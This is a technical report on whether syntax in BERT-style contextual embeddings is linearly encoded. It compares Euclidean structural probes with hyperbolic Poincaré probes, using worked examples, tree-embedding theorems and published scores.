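# Whether syntax in contextual embeddings needs nonlinear, hyperbolic or information-theoretic probes

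## What a structural probe measures, and three meanings of "linearly encoded"

Language models such as BERT represent each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. They learn these vectors from text without grammatical annotation. Since 2019 researchers have recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure from these vectors using only one matrix and a distance formula. Many took this as a sign that the models encode syntax "linearly". Later work reported that methods using curved spaces or nonlinear functions recover more, and some researchers doubted that accuracy is the right thing to measure. How much these results disagree depends on what "linearly encoded" means, and the literature uses the phrase in at least three ways.

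A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a linguistic property from a language model's vectors, while the language model stays frozen. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) built the structural probe to look for whole sentence trees inside BERT and ELMo, two early models that produce contextual embeddings.

### One sentence and its ten distances

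The vectors are contextual embeddings. Older systems stored one vector per word form, so "bark" had the same vector in a sentence about dogs as in one about trees. BERT and similar models compute a new vector for each word in each sentence at every layer. BERT-base has 12 layers with 768 numbers per word, and BERT-large has 24 layers with 1,024. Each contextual embedding therefore belongs to a particular layer, and results can differ a good deal between layers of the same model.

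The structure is a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to the word it depends on. In "The dog she adopted barked", the root is "barked". "Dog" attaches to "barked" as its subject, "The" and "adopted" attach to "dog", and "she" attaches to "adopted". The tree has five words and four edges.

Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two words. "Dog" and "barked" are three places apart in the sentence but only one edge apart in the tree. "Adopted" and "barked" are next to each other in the sentence but two edges apart, because the path between them runs through "dog". The distances between all pairs of words carry the same information as the undirected tree, since an edge joins every pair at distance 1 and the other distances can be counted along the paths. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this equivalence in *A Tale of a Probe and a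 Parser*.

It lets Hewitt and Manning turn the search for a tree into a search for distances. Write h_i for the embedding of word i, with m numbers in it. The probe's only parameters are the entries of a matrix B with r rows and m columns. Multiplication by B projects each embedding to a vector of r numbers, and the predicted distance between words i and j is

||B(h_i − h_j)||²

In words: subtract one embedding from the other, project the difference, square each of the r resulting numbers and add them up. One matrix B has to serve for all sentences. Training compares these predictions with the true tree distances d(i, j) in a corpus that linguists have parsed by hand. For a sentence of n words the loss is

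(1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | d(i, j) − ||B(h_i − h_j)||² |

which is the average absolute error over all n² ordered pairs of words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating. Gradient descent then adjusts B to lower the total over the training sentences.

Suppose that a trained probe returned the following values for the example (they are invented, though five points in Euclidean space could produce them):

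| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The – dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| The – she | 3 | 2.6 |
| The – adopted | 2 | 2.2 |
| The – barked | 2 | 2.4 |
| dog – she | 2 | 1.9 |
| dog – adopted | 1 | 1.1 |
| dog – barked | 1 | 1.6 |
| she – adopted | 1 | 0.8 |
| she – barked | 3 | 2.3 |
| adopted – barked | 2 | 1.4 |

The ten absolute errors add up to 3.4. Each pair counts in both orders, so the loss for this sentence is 6.8/25, or about 0.27.

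Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because they found that this worked better than using the plain distance. The next section covers the geometric reason that Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Squaring at prediction time doesn't change the recovered tree, since it leaves the order of the distances unchanged.

The distances in the table don't show whether "dog" depends on "barked" or the reverse, so the method also includes a depth probe with its own matrix. This probe is trained so that the squared length of a word's projected embedding, ||Bh_i||², approximates the word's depth, which is the number of edges between it and the root: 0 for "barked", 1 for "dog", 2 for "The" and "adopted", and 3 for "she". When two words are linked, the shallower one is the head. On layer 16 of BERT-large, the depth probe identified the correct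 root in 90.1% of test sentences. The debate over linearity has mostly concerned the distance probe, and from here on "structural probe" means that one unless otherwise stated.

### Two scores that can disagree

Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to start from any word and keep adding the shortest link that reaches a new one. Starting from "The", the first link goes to "dog" (0.9), the second from "dog" to "adopted" (1.1), and the third from "adopted" to "she" (0.8). The shortest link to the remaining word, "barked", is from "adopted" (1.4), so the probe attaches the verb there instead of to the correct word, "dog" (1.6).

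The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that this tree contains. It contains three of the four, so its UUAS is 75%. A baseline that links each word to the next one gets two of the four.

DSpr, the distance Spearman correlation, uses all the distances but ignores their exact size. For each word, it is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the other words, one by true distance and one by predicted distance. It equals 1 when the rankings agree completely. From "barked", the true order is "dog", then "The" and "adopted" in a tie, then "she". The predicted order is "adopted", "dog", "she", "The", which gives a correlation of 0.32. The correlations for the other four words are higher: 0.95 for "The", 0.77 for "dog", 0.95 for "she" and 0.89 for "adopted". The average over all five words is 0.78. These figures leave out each word's distance of zero to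 itself. For a whole corpus, Hewitt and Manning average first over sentences of equal length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

A probe can do well on one score and worse on the other. If it returned 1 for each linked pair in the example and 2 for every other pair, UUAS would be 100%, but DSpr would be about 0.89 because the predictions don't separate distance 2 from distance 3. Hall Maudslay and colleagues showed that this matters in practice. They kept the matrix B and the distance function and changed only the loss, penalising the probe when the true tree's total predicted distance exceeded that of the minimum spanning tree. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, this "parser" beat the structural probe on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but lost on DSpr in all nine. When they recomputed the distances from each predicted tree before correlating, the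 average DSpr gap between the two methods shrank to 0.0006.

Two probes' scores can differ by several points solely because their training objectives differ, even when the embeddings contain the same information and the distance has the same form. Any direct comparison of probes has to account for this.

In the original experiments, on newspaper English from the Penn Treebank, the structural probe reached a UUAS of 79.8 and a DSpr of 0.85 on layer 7 of BERT-base. On BERT-large, it scored 82.5 and 0.86 on layer 15, and 81.7 and 0.87 on layer 16. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 77.0 and 0.83. The baseline that links each word to the next scored 48.9 and 0.58.

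### Why researchers wanted a weak probe

Hewitt and Manning expected from the start that a deep neural network trained on the same embeddings would parse better than their probe. They did not want one because a strong enough model can learn to parse by itself, and its accuracy then reflects its own training as much as the embeddings.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from an embedding that preserves its input. To measure this risk, they introduced control tasks. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word form in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same across sentences. The embeddings would not be expected to encode these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy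 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 97.2% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. On the harder task of finding each word's head, the network with default settings reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe (one that multiplies two embeddings through a matrix), but it scored 93.0% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's figures show that the network had ample capacity to memorise, though not that its extra 3.3 points came from memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this check as the answer to the worry about memorisation.

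The structural probe's baselines help show how much of its score depends on the representations it is given. The probe reached a UUAS of only 26.8 on ELMo's context-free word vectors and 51.7 on weighted averages of those vectors, barely above the score from linking each word to the next. The strongest baseline passed the word vectors through a network with random, untrained weights, and the probe scored 59.8 on the output. The probe evidently cannot parse from just any informative input, but part of its score does not require a trained contextual network.

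A simple probe will also miss any property that a model stores in a form the probe cannot extract, and researchers have defended more complex probes on this ground. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an online explainer of the method, concedes that a probe can determine only whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

### Three things "linear" can mean

In the weakest sense, a property is "linearly encoded" if a low-rank linear projection of the embedding preserves it, so that one can discard most dimensions and still recover the property from the rest, possibly with a nonlinear function. This report calls it the linear subspace meaning. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a strict version, in which the subspace contains all of the information about a concept.

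The linear readout meaning also restricts the function. The property itself, or the score used to assign a category, must be an affine function Wh + b of the embedding h, meaning a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. Ordinary linear classifiers test for this.

In the third sense, a feature is an additive direction, meaning a vector v that adds the feature when added to an embedding and removes it when subtracted. In the textbook example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

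The last two meanings are different claims, although both describe a feature with a list of m numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A re-expresses all embeddings in new coordinates, a vector v that is added to an embedding becomes Av, but a weight vector w that reads a feature must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep the readings the same. The vector that best detects a feature therefore can't be identified with the vector that best inserts it without some further choice of geometry.

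All three meanings fall under the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions or linear subspaces of their activation space, which contains the embeddings. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the term's current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, and they count 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025 alone. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has known counterexamples, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for any such claim, and to say whether it concerns how a representation forms or whether the model later uses it. No probe can establish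 that the model uses a representation without an intervention.

The structural probe predates most of this. Lee and colleagues leave it out of their survey because, they argue, its linearity was a precaution to stop the probe from learning to parse, not a hypothesis about the model. Later authors have read more into its linearity. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, say that all such probes assume linguistic structure is "linearly readable".

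### What the structural probe tests

Only the first of the three meanings is at stake in a structural probe. B is linear, but the step after it is not. Written out, the predicted distance is

(h_i − h_j)ᵀ BᵀB (h_i − h_j)

which is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, two at a time. Double the difference between two embeddings and the predicted distance grows fourfold. The readout is quadratic.

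No training method could make the distance probe affine. Suppose the predicted distance were u·h_i + w·h_j + c, for fixed vectors u and w and a constant c. Every word is at distance zero from itself, so (u + w)·h + c must be zero for every embedding h. Unless the embeddings all lie in a hyperplane, this forces w = −u and c = 0, which leaves u·(h_i − h_j). That expression changes sign when the two words are swapped, but distance does not, so u must also be zero and the formula predicts zero for every pair. An affine function of two embeddings therefore cannot give tree distance, for BERT or any other model. An affine function of h_i could in principle predict depth, because depth belongs to a single word. However, Hewitt and Manning's depth probe uses a squared norm, so it does not test whether an affine function would work.

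As for additive directions, the experiment adds nothing to any embedding and never looks at what the model does next. The formula also gives little reason to expect a direction for syntactic distance. Adding the same vector v to all the words of a sentence leaves every predicted distance as it was. Adding it to word i alone changes the distance to word j by

2 B(h_i − h_j)·Bv + ||Bv||²

and the first term depends on where the two words already were. The same push can move a word closer to one neighbour and away from another. Hewitt and Manning do compare their finding to word analogies, but the comparison is between two global regularities of a vector space, and it does not make tree distance a vector offset.

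The meaning of the remaining claim, about a subspace, depends entirely on the rank of B, the number of dimensions that the projection keeps. In their main experiments, Hewitt and Manning let B be square, 768 by 768 for BERT-base. A full-rank square matrix is invertible, so it loses no information. If a model's embeddings contain any information about syntax, some full-rank linear map therefore preserves it, because the identity matrix does. A good score at full rank still shows that some choice of B makes squared distance track tree distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether this requires a trained B by computing distances on the raw activations of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, which is equivalent to setting B to the identity. They recovered syntactic links far less accurately than with a trained B. The raw activations contain all the information available to the trained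 probe, but their directions are not scaled correctly for plain distance to recover the links as well.

The claim can fail at low rank. With r = 64 on BERT-base, the probe ignores at least 704 of the 768 dimensions, and two words whose embeddings differ only in those dimensions get a predicted distance of zero. Hewitt and Manning retrained the probe at a series of ranks and found that accuracy stopped rising at about 64 or 128 for ELMo and both sizes of BERT. This plateau is the real evidence for linear encoding in the original work. A probe of rank 64 has about 49,000 parameters, compared with about 590,000 for the square one. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, saw the same plateau in multilingual BERT and called the space spanned by the rows of B a "syntactic subspace". A rank of 64 has since become a convention. *Probing LLMs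 for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, applies the probe to large language models at rank 64 without testing that choice again.

Even so, a low rank is less remarkable than it may seem. Coenen and colleagues trained a similar projection to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in BERT-base, and compared it with random matrices of the same shape. At 64 dimensions, the trained projection reached 70.2% accuracy and the random one 68.0%, compared with 70.7% for a random matrix at full size. The experiment tested word senses rather than syntax, but it shows that a random 64-dimensional projection can preserve much of the information a task needs.

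The plateau also depends on the readout. It shows that squared distance gains nothing from further dimensions, but those dimensions could still hold syntax, so the plateau does not establish the strict version of the subspace claim. A different function of the same 64 numbers might recover more of the tree, which is a possibility that hyperbolic and kernel probes are designed to test.

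## What mathematics says about trees in flat and curved space

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced the Poincaré probe in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. They chose hyperbolic space partly because Euclidean space has "intrinsic difficulties" with trees. This is true of ordinary Euclidean distance, but the structural probe fits tree distance with squared Euclidean distance, and squaring removes most of the difficulty.

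### A star with three leaves

In "The dog she adopted barked", the word "dog" has three neighbours in the dependency tree: "The", "adopted" and "barked". These four words form a star with "dog" at the centre. Each leaf is at tree distance 1 from the centre and 2 from every other leaf.

Suppose that four points in Euclidean space had exactly these distances. "The" and "adopted" are each 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other, so the path between them through "dog" is as long as the direct one. "Dog" must therefore be the midpoint of the straight line between them. By the same reasoning, "dog" is also the midpoint between "The" and "barked". "Adopted" and "barked" must then be the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The argument holds in any number of dimensions. Coenen and colleagues, who give this proof, conclude that ordinary Euclidean distance can exactly reproduce only chains.

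The error for this small star is modest, since leaves spaced at 120° around the centre are √3, or about 1.73, apart instead of 2. The error grows with the number of leaves, because k points at distance 1 from a centre always include a pair no further apart than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)), a bound that falls towards 1.41 as k increases.

Squared distance can match all six tree distances exactly. If "dog" is at the origin and the three leaves are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each leaf is at squared distance 1 from "dog". The difference between two leaves has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so their squared distance is 2.

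Coenen and colleagues show that no power of the distance below 2 works for every tree. A power of 1.5 fails for a star with five leaves, and 1.9 fails for one with 28, because even the best arrangement puts some pair of leaves too close together. A theorem of Schoenberg's shows that powers above 2 work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

### One perpendicular step per edge

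The construction for the star extends to every tree. Coenen and colleagues call an arrangement of points "Pythagorean" if its squared distances equal the tree distances, and they prove that any tree with n nodes has one in n − 1 dimensions. Place the root at the origin and give each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. Then place each word at the position of its head plus the vector of the edge between them. With e1 to e4 as the four edge vectors, the example sentence looks like this:

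| Word | Position | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| barked | 0 | 0 |
| dog | e1 | 1 |
| The | e1 + e2 | 2 |
| adopted | e1 + e3 | 2 |
| she | e1 + e3 + e4 | 3 |

Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the vectors for the edges that their paths from the root share. This leaves one vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each edge on the path between the two words. These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the difference is the number of edges on that path. For "The" and "she", the difference is e2 − e3 − e4, and its squared length is 3, the correct tree distance. The squared lengths in the last column equal the words' depths, so this arrangement would also satisfy the depth probe.

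An exact arrangement needs at least n − 1 dimensions. The distances between points determine their shape, apart from shifting, rotating and reflecting the whole set, so every exact arrangement of a given tree has the shape just described. A five-word sentence therefore requires four dimensions, and a projection of rank 64 can hold the exact tree of any sentence of up to 65 words, which includes every sentence in Hewitt and Manning's DSpr average. Different sentences can share the same dimensions because the probe compares words only within a sentence.

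Coenen and colleagues also describe a looser version, the random-branch embedding, in which the edge vectors need not be exactly perpendicular. Each edge gets a random Gaussian vector in d dimensions, scaled so that its squared length averages 1. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between words m edges apart averages m. Its standard deviation is m√(2/d), so the typical error is about 5% of m in 768 dimensions and about 18% in 64. This standard deviation follows from their proof, although the formula printed in the paper is different.

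A random-branch embedding requires only local information, because each word's position depends on its head's position and one new vector. Coenen and colleagues suggest that this simplicity could make Pythagorean embeddings a useful alternative to hyperbolic ones. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) also consider squared distance natural for trees. Following Chi and colleagues, they suggest that the difference between two projected embeddings may encode the type of dependency, such as an adjective modifying a noun.

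Tree distances can't be exact if each type of dependency is represented only by one fixed vector. If every adjective's position were its noun's position plus the same vector, two adjectives modifying one noun would land on the same point, giving a squared distance of 0 instead of 2. Two successive edges of the same type would give a squared distance of 4 instead of 2. In a Pythagorean tree, at least part of each edge vector therefore has to be specific to that edge.

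### Why hyperbolic space suits trees

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, so it has more room at a given distance from a point than flat space does. A circle of radius r has circumference 2πr in a flat plane and 2π sinh r in the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1. For large r, the hyperbolic circumference grows about 2.7-fold with every unit of radius.

The number of nodes at each level of a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) considers a regular tree with branching factor b, which has (b + 1)b^(ℓ−1) nodes at depth ℓ. With b = 2, there are 1,536 nodes at depth 10. If they were spread evenly around a flat circle of radius 10, the arc between neighbours would be about 0.04 units long. Around a hyperbolic circle of the same radius, it would be about 45 units long. Hyperbolic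 space has room for the tree in two dimensions, while flat space can make room by adding more.

Hyperbolic distances also resemble path lengths in a tree. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) explains this with two points at equal distance from the origin. As the points move outwards, the length of the shortest route between them approaches that of the route through the origin, just as the path between two siblings in a tree runs through their parent. In the three-leaf star, the distance between two leaves should equal the length of the route through the centre. When the star is drawn with angles of 120°, the direct distance in flat space is 87% of that length at any size. In the hyperbolic plane it is 89% for edges of length 1, 95% for length 3 and 99% for length 10. It never reaches 100%, because the argument about points lying directly opposite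 each other also holds in hyperbolic space.

How well a tree fits in hyperbolic space depends on scale. *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane* (Sarkar, 2011) uses this to prove that any finite tree can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane with distortion as close to 1 as desired. Distortion is the largest factor by which the embedding stretches any distance, multiplied by the largest factor by which it shrinks one, so scaling all distances equally doesn't change it. Sarkar multiplies all edge lengths by a common factor and places the branches at each node inside separate cones. Where a path turns from one cone into another, the direct route is shorter than the path by at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to the edges' length once they are long enough.

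Euclidean distance in the plane distorts trees much more. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proves a general guarantee only on the order of √n for the distortion of trees with n nodes and edges of length 1. Adding dimensions helps, but a theorem by Bourgain, cited by De Sa and colleagues, implies that no number of dimensions brings the distortion of every tree arbitrarily close to 1.

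Hyperbolic embeddings need high numerical precision to achieve low distortion. In the Poincaré ball, which represents all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, points far from the centre lie extremely close to the boundary. De Sa and colleagues calculate that expressing a distance d takes about d bits, compared with about log d in Euclidean space. By their formula, an edge length of about 14 guarantees a worst-case distortion of at most 1.1 when no node has more than three neighbours. Points can lie only about 17 units from the centre with standard 32-bit numbers and about 37 with 64-bit numbers, so a tree with this edge length can extend only one or two edges from the centre.

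Extra dimensions reduce the required edge length for bushy trees but do little for long, thin ones. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025) restates the result that extra dimensions stop helping once their number exceeds roughly the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours any node has. De Sa and colleagues therefore expect hyperbolic embeddings to struggle with long chains, which fit exactly on a line in flat space.

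The best-known experimental evidence for hyperbolic embeddings comes from WordNet, a database that arranges tens of thousands of noun meanings in a hierarchy. Nickel and Kiela trained embeddings of the nouns without a language model and measured how well the distances between them recovered the hierarchy's links. With 200 dimensions, their hyperbolic (Poincaré) embeddings scored 87 and Euclidean embeddings scored 17 on a ranking measure where 100 is perfect.

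Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with the original authors' code and could not reproduce the weak Euclidean result:

| Dimensions | Euclidean | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 85.6 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| 200 | 92.2 | 89.3 |

When Bansal and Benton confined the Euclidean embeddings to a ball of radius 1, the scores dropped back to about the original level. They suspect that the original experiment imposed this limit, which Poincaré embeddings need and Euclidean ones don't. Nickel and Kiela attributed the discrepancy to a regularisation method that they had since switched off. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, still cite the poor results of a 200-dimensional Euclidean model as evidence for hyperbolic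 space.

Bansal and Benton's results are a better guide to how much a probe might gain from hyperbolic space. The advantage is enormous at 20 dimensions or fewer and gone by about 50, even for a hierarchy far larger than any sentence. But their tests measured the ranking of related nouns, which is a looser requirement than reproducing every tree distance.

In *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, Rawal and Vishwanath (2026) prove that when a tree of depth R with branching factor m is embedded in a Euclidean ball of fixed radius in k dimensions, the distance between some leaves at least R edges apart must shrink roughly like exp(−R log m / 2k). A smooth function of position cannot distinguish leaves that are very close together. For a binary tree of depth 5, about as deep as a fully branching sentence of 50 words can be, the exponential factor is 0.42 in two dimensions but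 0.97 in 64, so it has almost no effect on a probe of rank 64.

### The distance that the theorems concern

Sarkar's theorem, De Sa and colleagues' analysis and Nickel and Kiela's embeddings all use hyperbolic distance itself. Chen and colleagues cite Sarkar's work and the growth of volume in hyperbolic space as motivation for their Poincaré probe, but they follow Hewitt and Manning in fitting squared distance to tree distance, so Sarkar's guarantee does not cover the probe.

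Sarkar's construction makes hyperbolic distance nearly proportional to path length, so the square of that distance is a poor match for tree distance. Two successive edges of length s lead to a point nearly 2s away, which gives a squared distance of nearly 4s². For squared distance to be proportional to tree distance, it would have to be 2s², twice the square of one edge.

The volume argument also weakens if squared distance has to equal tree distance, because a word at depth ℓ then belongs at radius √ℓ instead of ℓ. At depth 9 the radius is 3, where a hyperbolic circle has a circumference of about 63, compared with 19 in the flat plane, so curvature still provides more room. But that room grows exponentially in √ℓ, while the number of nodes in a regular tree grows exponentially in ℓ. For any fixed rank and curvature, a deep enough regular tree will have too many nodes to fit at the required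 distances.

Squared hyperbolic and squared Euclidean distance can be similar on a small tree, such as the three-leaf star. At curvature −1, squared hyperbolic distance reproduces the star exactly if the leaves are at angles of about 82° to each other, instead of 90° as in flat space. Both embeddings need three dimensions.

De Sa and colleagues also recommend squaring hyperbolic distance during training, but for a numerical reason. The derivative of the plain distance is singular where two points meet, and squaring removes the singularity. This may make a squared probe easier to train, but it does not make squared hyperbolic distance a better model of a tree.

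### What to expect from a probe

For sentences of ordinary length, 64 Euclidean dimensions are enough to represent each tree exactly, so the mathematics gives no reason to expect a rank-64 Euclidean probe to fail. If a hyperbolic probe of the same rank still scores higher on these sentences, the cause must be how the model's embeddings are arranged or how well each probe trains.

Below rank n − 1, a Euclidean probe has to approximate tree distances, and the extra room in hyperbolic space could help. A benefit is most likely at low rank, on trees that are both deep and bushy. Depth alone is not enough, because a deep tree with few branches is close to a chain, and a 50-word sentence cannot branch fully for more than about five levels. For the Poincaré probe, these are expectations rather than theorems, because it squares the hyperbolic distance.

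The existence of a good embedding is also no evidence that a language model uses it. The Pythagorean theorem for trees applies to any tree over the words of a sentence, including one that wrongly attaches "she" to "The". In the proof, each word can be placed anywhere, whereas a probe must use the positions that BERT computed and apply the same matrix to every sentence. Experiments are needed to find out whether some matrix turns those positions into the correct trees.

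In an exact Pythagorean embedding, the squared distance between linked words is always 1. Coenen and colleagues measured this distance in layer 16 of BERT-large after applying Hewitt and Manning's projection. The average ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of dependency, so the projected embeddings form only an approximate tree. The researchers take these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

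## Hyperbolic probes and direct measurements of curvature

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested whether a hyperbolic probe recovers more syntax from BERT than a Euclidean one. They kept Hewitt and Manning's data, loss and evaluation scores but measured distance in hyperbolic space, and recovered about four percentage points more of the links in the dependency trees. They took this to suggest that the geometry of BERT's syntax may not be Euclidean, but the shape of BERT's embeddings is only one possible reason for the improvement.

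### From an embedding to a hyperbolic distance

The Poincaré probe starts like the structural probe. A matrix P projects each embedding h linearly, from 768 numbers in BERT-base to 64.

An exponential map then places the projected vector v = Ph inside the Poincaré ball:

exp₀(v) = tanh(||v||) · v/||v||

This keeps the direction of v and squeezes its length into the range from 0 to 1. A vector of length 0.55 ends up halfway to the boundary, and one of length 1.47 ends up 90% of the way there.

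Next, a 64-by-64 matrix Q acts on the points in the ball through Möbius multiplication, the hyperbolic counterpart of multiplying a vector by a matrix. Patil and colleagues give the formula for a point p:

Q ⊗ p = exp₀(Q log₀(p))

Here log₀ is the inverse of exp₀, so the formula maps the point back to flat space, multiplies it by Q and returns it to the ball. Because p is exp₀(Ph), the result is exp₀(QPh), so a single matrix equal to QP could replace P and Q. Chen and colleagues call Q theoretically redundant and say they use it mainly to keep training numerically stable.

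Finally, the probe computes the hyperbolic distance between two points x and y and squares it:

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2||x − y||² / ((1 − ||x||²)(1 − ||y||²)))

The two factors in the denominator approach zero near the boundary, so small steps there cover large hyperbolic distances. Training fits d² to the tree distances with the same loss as before.

The probe has about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 590,000 for Hewitt and Manning's square matrix. Everything it uses from BERT still passes through a linear projection to 64 dimensions, so, like the structural probe, it tests whether syntax is "linearly encoded" in the sense of being recoverable from a linear subspace, but it uses a different readout.

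Squaring a distance never changes which of two pairs is closer, but the map into the ball can. The following distances show how:

| Pair of points in the ball | Flat distance before the map | Straight-line distance in the ball | Hyperbolic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite each other, both at norm 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Both at norm 0.9, 0.8 apart | 1.31 | 0.80 | 4.29 |
| Both at norm 0.9, 0.6 apart | 0.98 | 0.60 | 3.73 |

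Inside the ball, the opposite points have the largest straight-line distance and the smallest hyperbolic distance. The hyperbolic order can also differ from the order of the distances before the map, which a structural probe with the same matrix would use. Before the map, the points 0.6 apart are closer together than the opposite points, but after it their hyperbolic distance is much larger. The minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so the two probes can recover different trees from the same projection.

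The hyperbolic readout also draws on more information, because hyperbolic distance depends on where two projected vectors lie relative to the origin, while squared Euclidean distance depends only on their difference. Suppose two projected vectors are one unit apart. If the origin is midway between them, the Poincaré probe predicts a squared distance of 4. If both vectors move two units at right angles to the line between them, their difference stays the same, but the prediction rises to about 29. Unlike the structural probe, the Poincaré probe can therefore use the lengths of the projected vectors to predict the distance between two words.

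### Higher scores on the Penn Treebank

Chen and colleagues trained their probes at rank 64 on the Penn Treebank, the same newspaper English that Hewitt and Manning used:

| Embeddings | UUAS, Euclidean | UUAS, Poincaré | DSpr, Euclidean | DSpr, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 (context-free) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
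| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On layer 7 of BERT-base and layer 16 of BERT-large, the Poincaré probe misses about a fifth fewer edges than the Euclidean probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had shown that changing only the loss can raise UUAS by more than this, but that it also lowers DSpr. The Poincaré and Euclidean probes use the same form of loss, and the Poincaré probe has higher UUAS and DSpr, so a trade-off between the two scores doesn't explain the gain.

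The gains were larger on longer sentences, and the Poincaré probe was also better at finding the types of dependency with the longest edges. Chen and colleagues suggest that Euclidean probes underestimate BERT's syntax because of their "incapacity of modeling trees". But squared Euclidean distance in 64 dimensions can exactly represent the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words, so that can't be the reason for a squared-distance probe of this rank. A better explanation would be that BERT's embeddings of long sentences are arranged so that squared Euclidean distances match tree distances poorly after any linear projection.

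When Chen and colleagues varied the probe's rank on layer 7 of BERT-base, the Poincaré probe's advantage over the Euclidean probe was especially large at low ranks. This matches the theory, because a flat space with few dimensions can only approximate the tree. Neither probe improved much beyond 64 dimensions. Both scored best on the middle layers of BERT-base, so changing the geometry did not alter the conclusion about where syntax is easiest to recover.

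### How much of the gain comes from curvature

The Euclidean scores in the comparison are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published for square matrices. The two sets of probes therefore seem to differ in rank and training as well as in geometry, and the depth results show that these other differences affect the scores.

Chen and colleagues also trained a Poincaré depth probe, which uses a word's squared hyperbolic distance from the origin to predict its depth in the tree. With a projection matrix A, the exponential map places a word at a hyperbolic distance of exactly 2||Ah|| from the origin, whatever the curvature. The predicted depth is then

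(2||Ah||)² = ||2Ah||²

This is the formula for Hewitt and Manning's Euclidean depth probe with matrix 2A. A Euclidean depth probe can therefore express everything the Poincaré version can. At rank 64, the Poincaré version can express less than a Euclidean probe with a square matrix.

It still scored higher than the Euclidean probe, identifying the root of 91.3% of sentences on BERT-base, compared with 88.0%. On ELMo's first layer and the two layers of BERT-large, the gains were between 1.6 and 1.9 points. Curvature can't explain these gains. The lower rank, the redundant matrix Q or details of the training procedure might have caused them, and any of these might have raised the distance scores too.

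Curvature does seem to matter for the distance probe. The study's best evidence for this is a further experiment on BERT-base, in which Chen and colleagues varied the curvature of the Poincaré ball. The best score came at about −1, and as the curvature approached zero, the scores converged on those of the Euclidean probe. If the training procedure had produced the whole gain, a nearly flat Poincaré probe should have kept it.

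The best curvature of −1 depends on the unit of tree distance as well as on BERT. Changing the curvature from −1 to −c has the same effect on the probe as keeping it at −1 and counting each edge as c instead of 1. With each edge counted as 4, the best curvature would have been about −1/4. The experiment therefore shows the scale at which a tree in hyperbolic space best fits BERT's embeddings.

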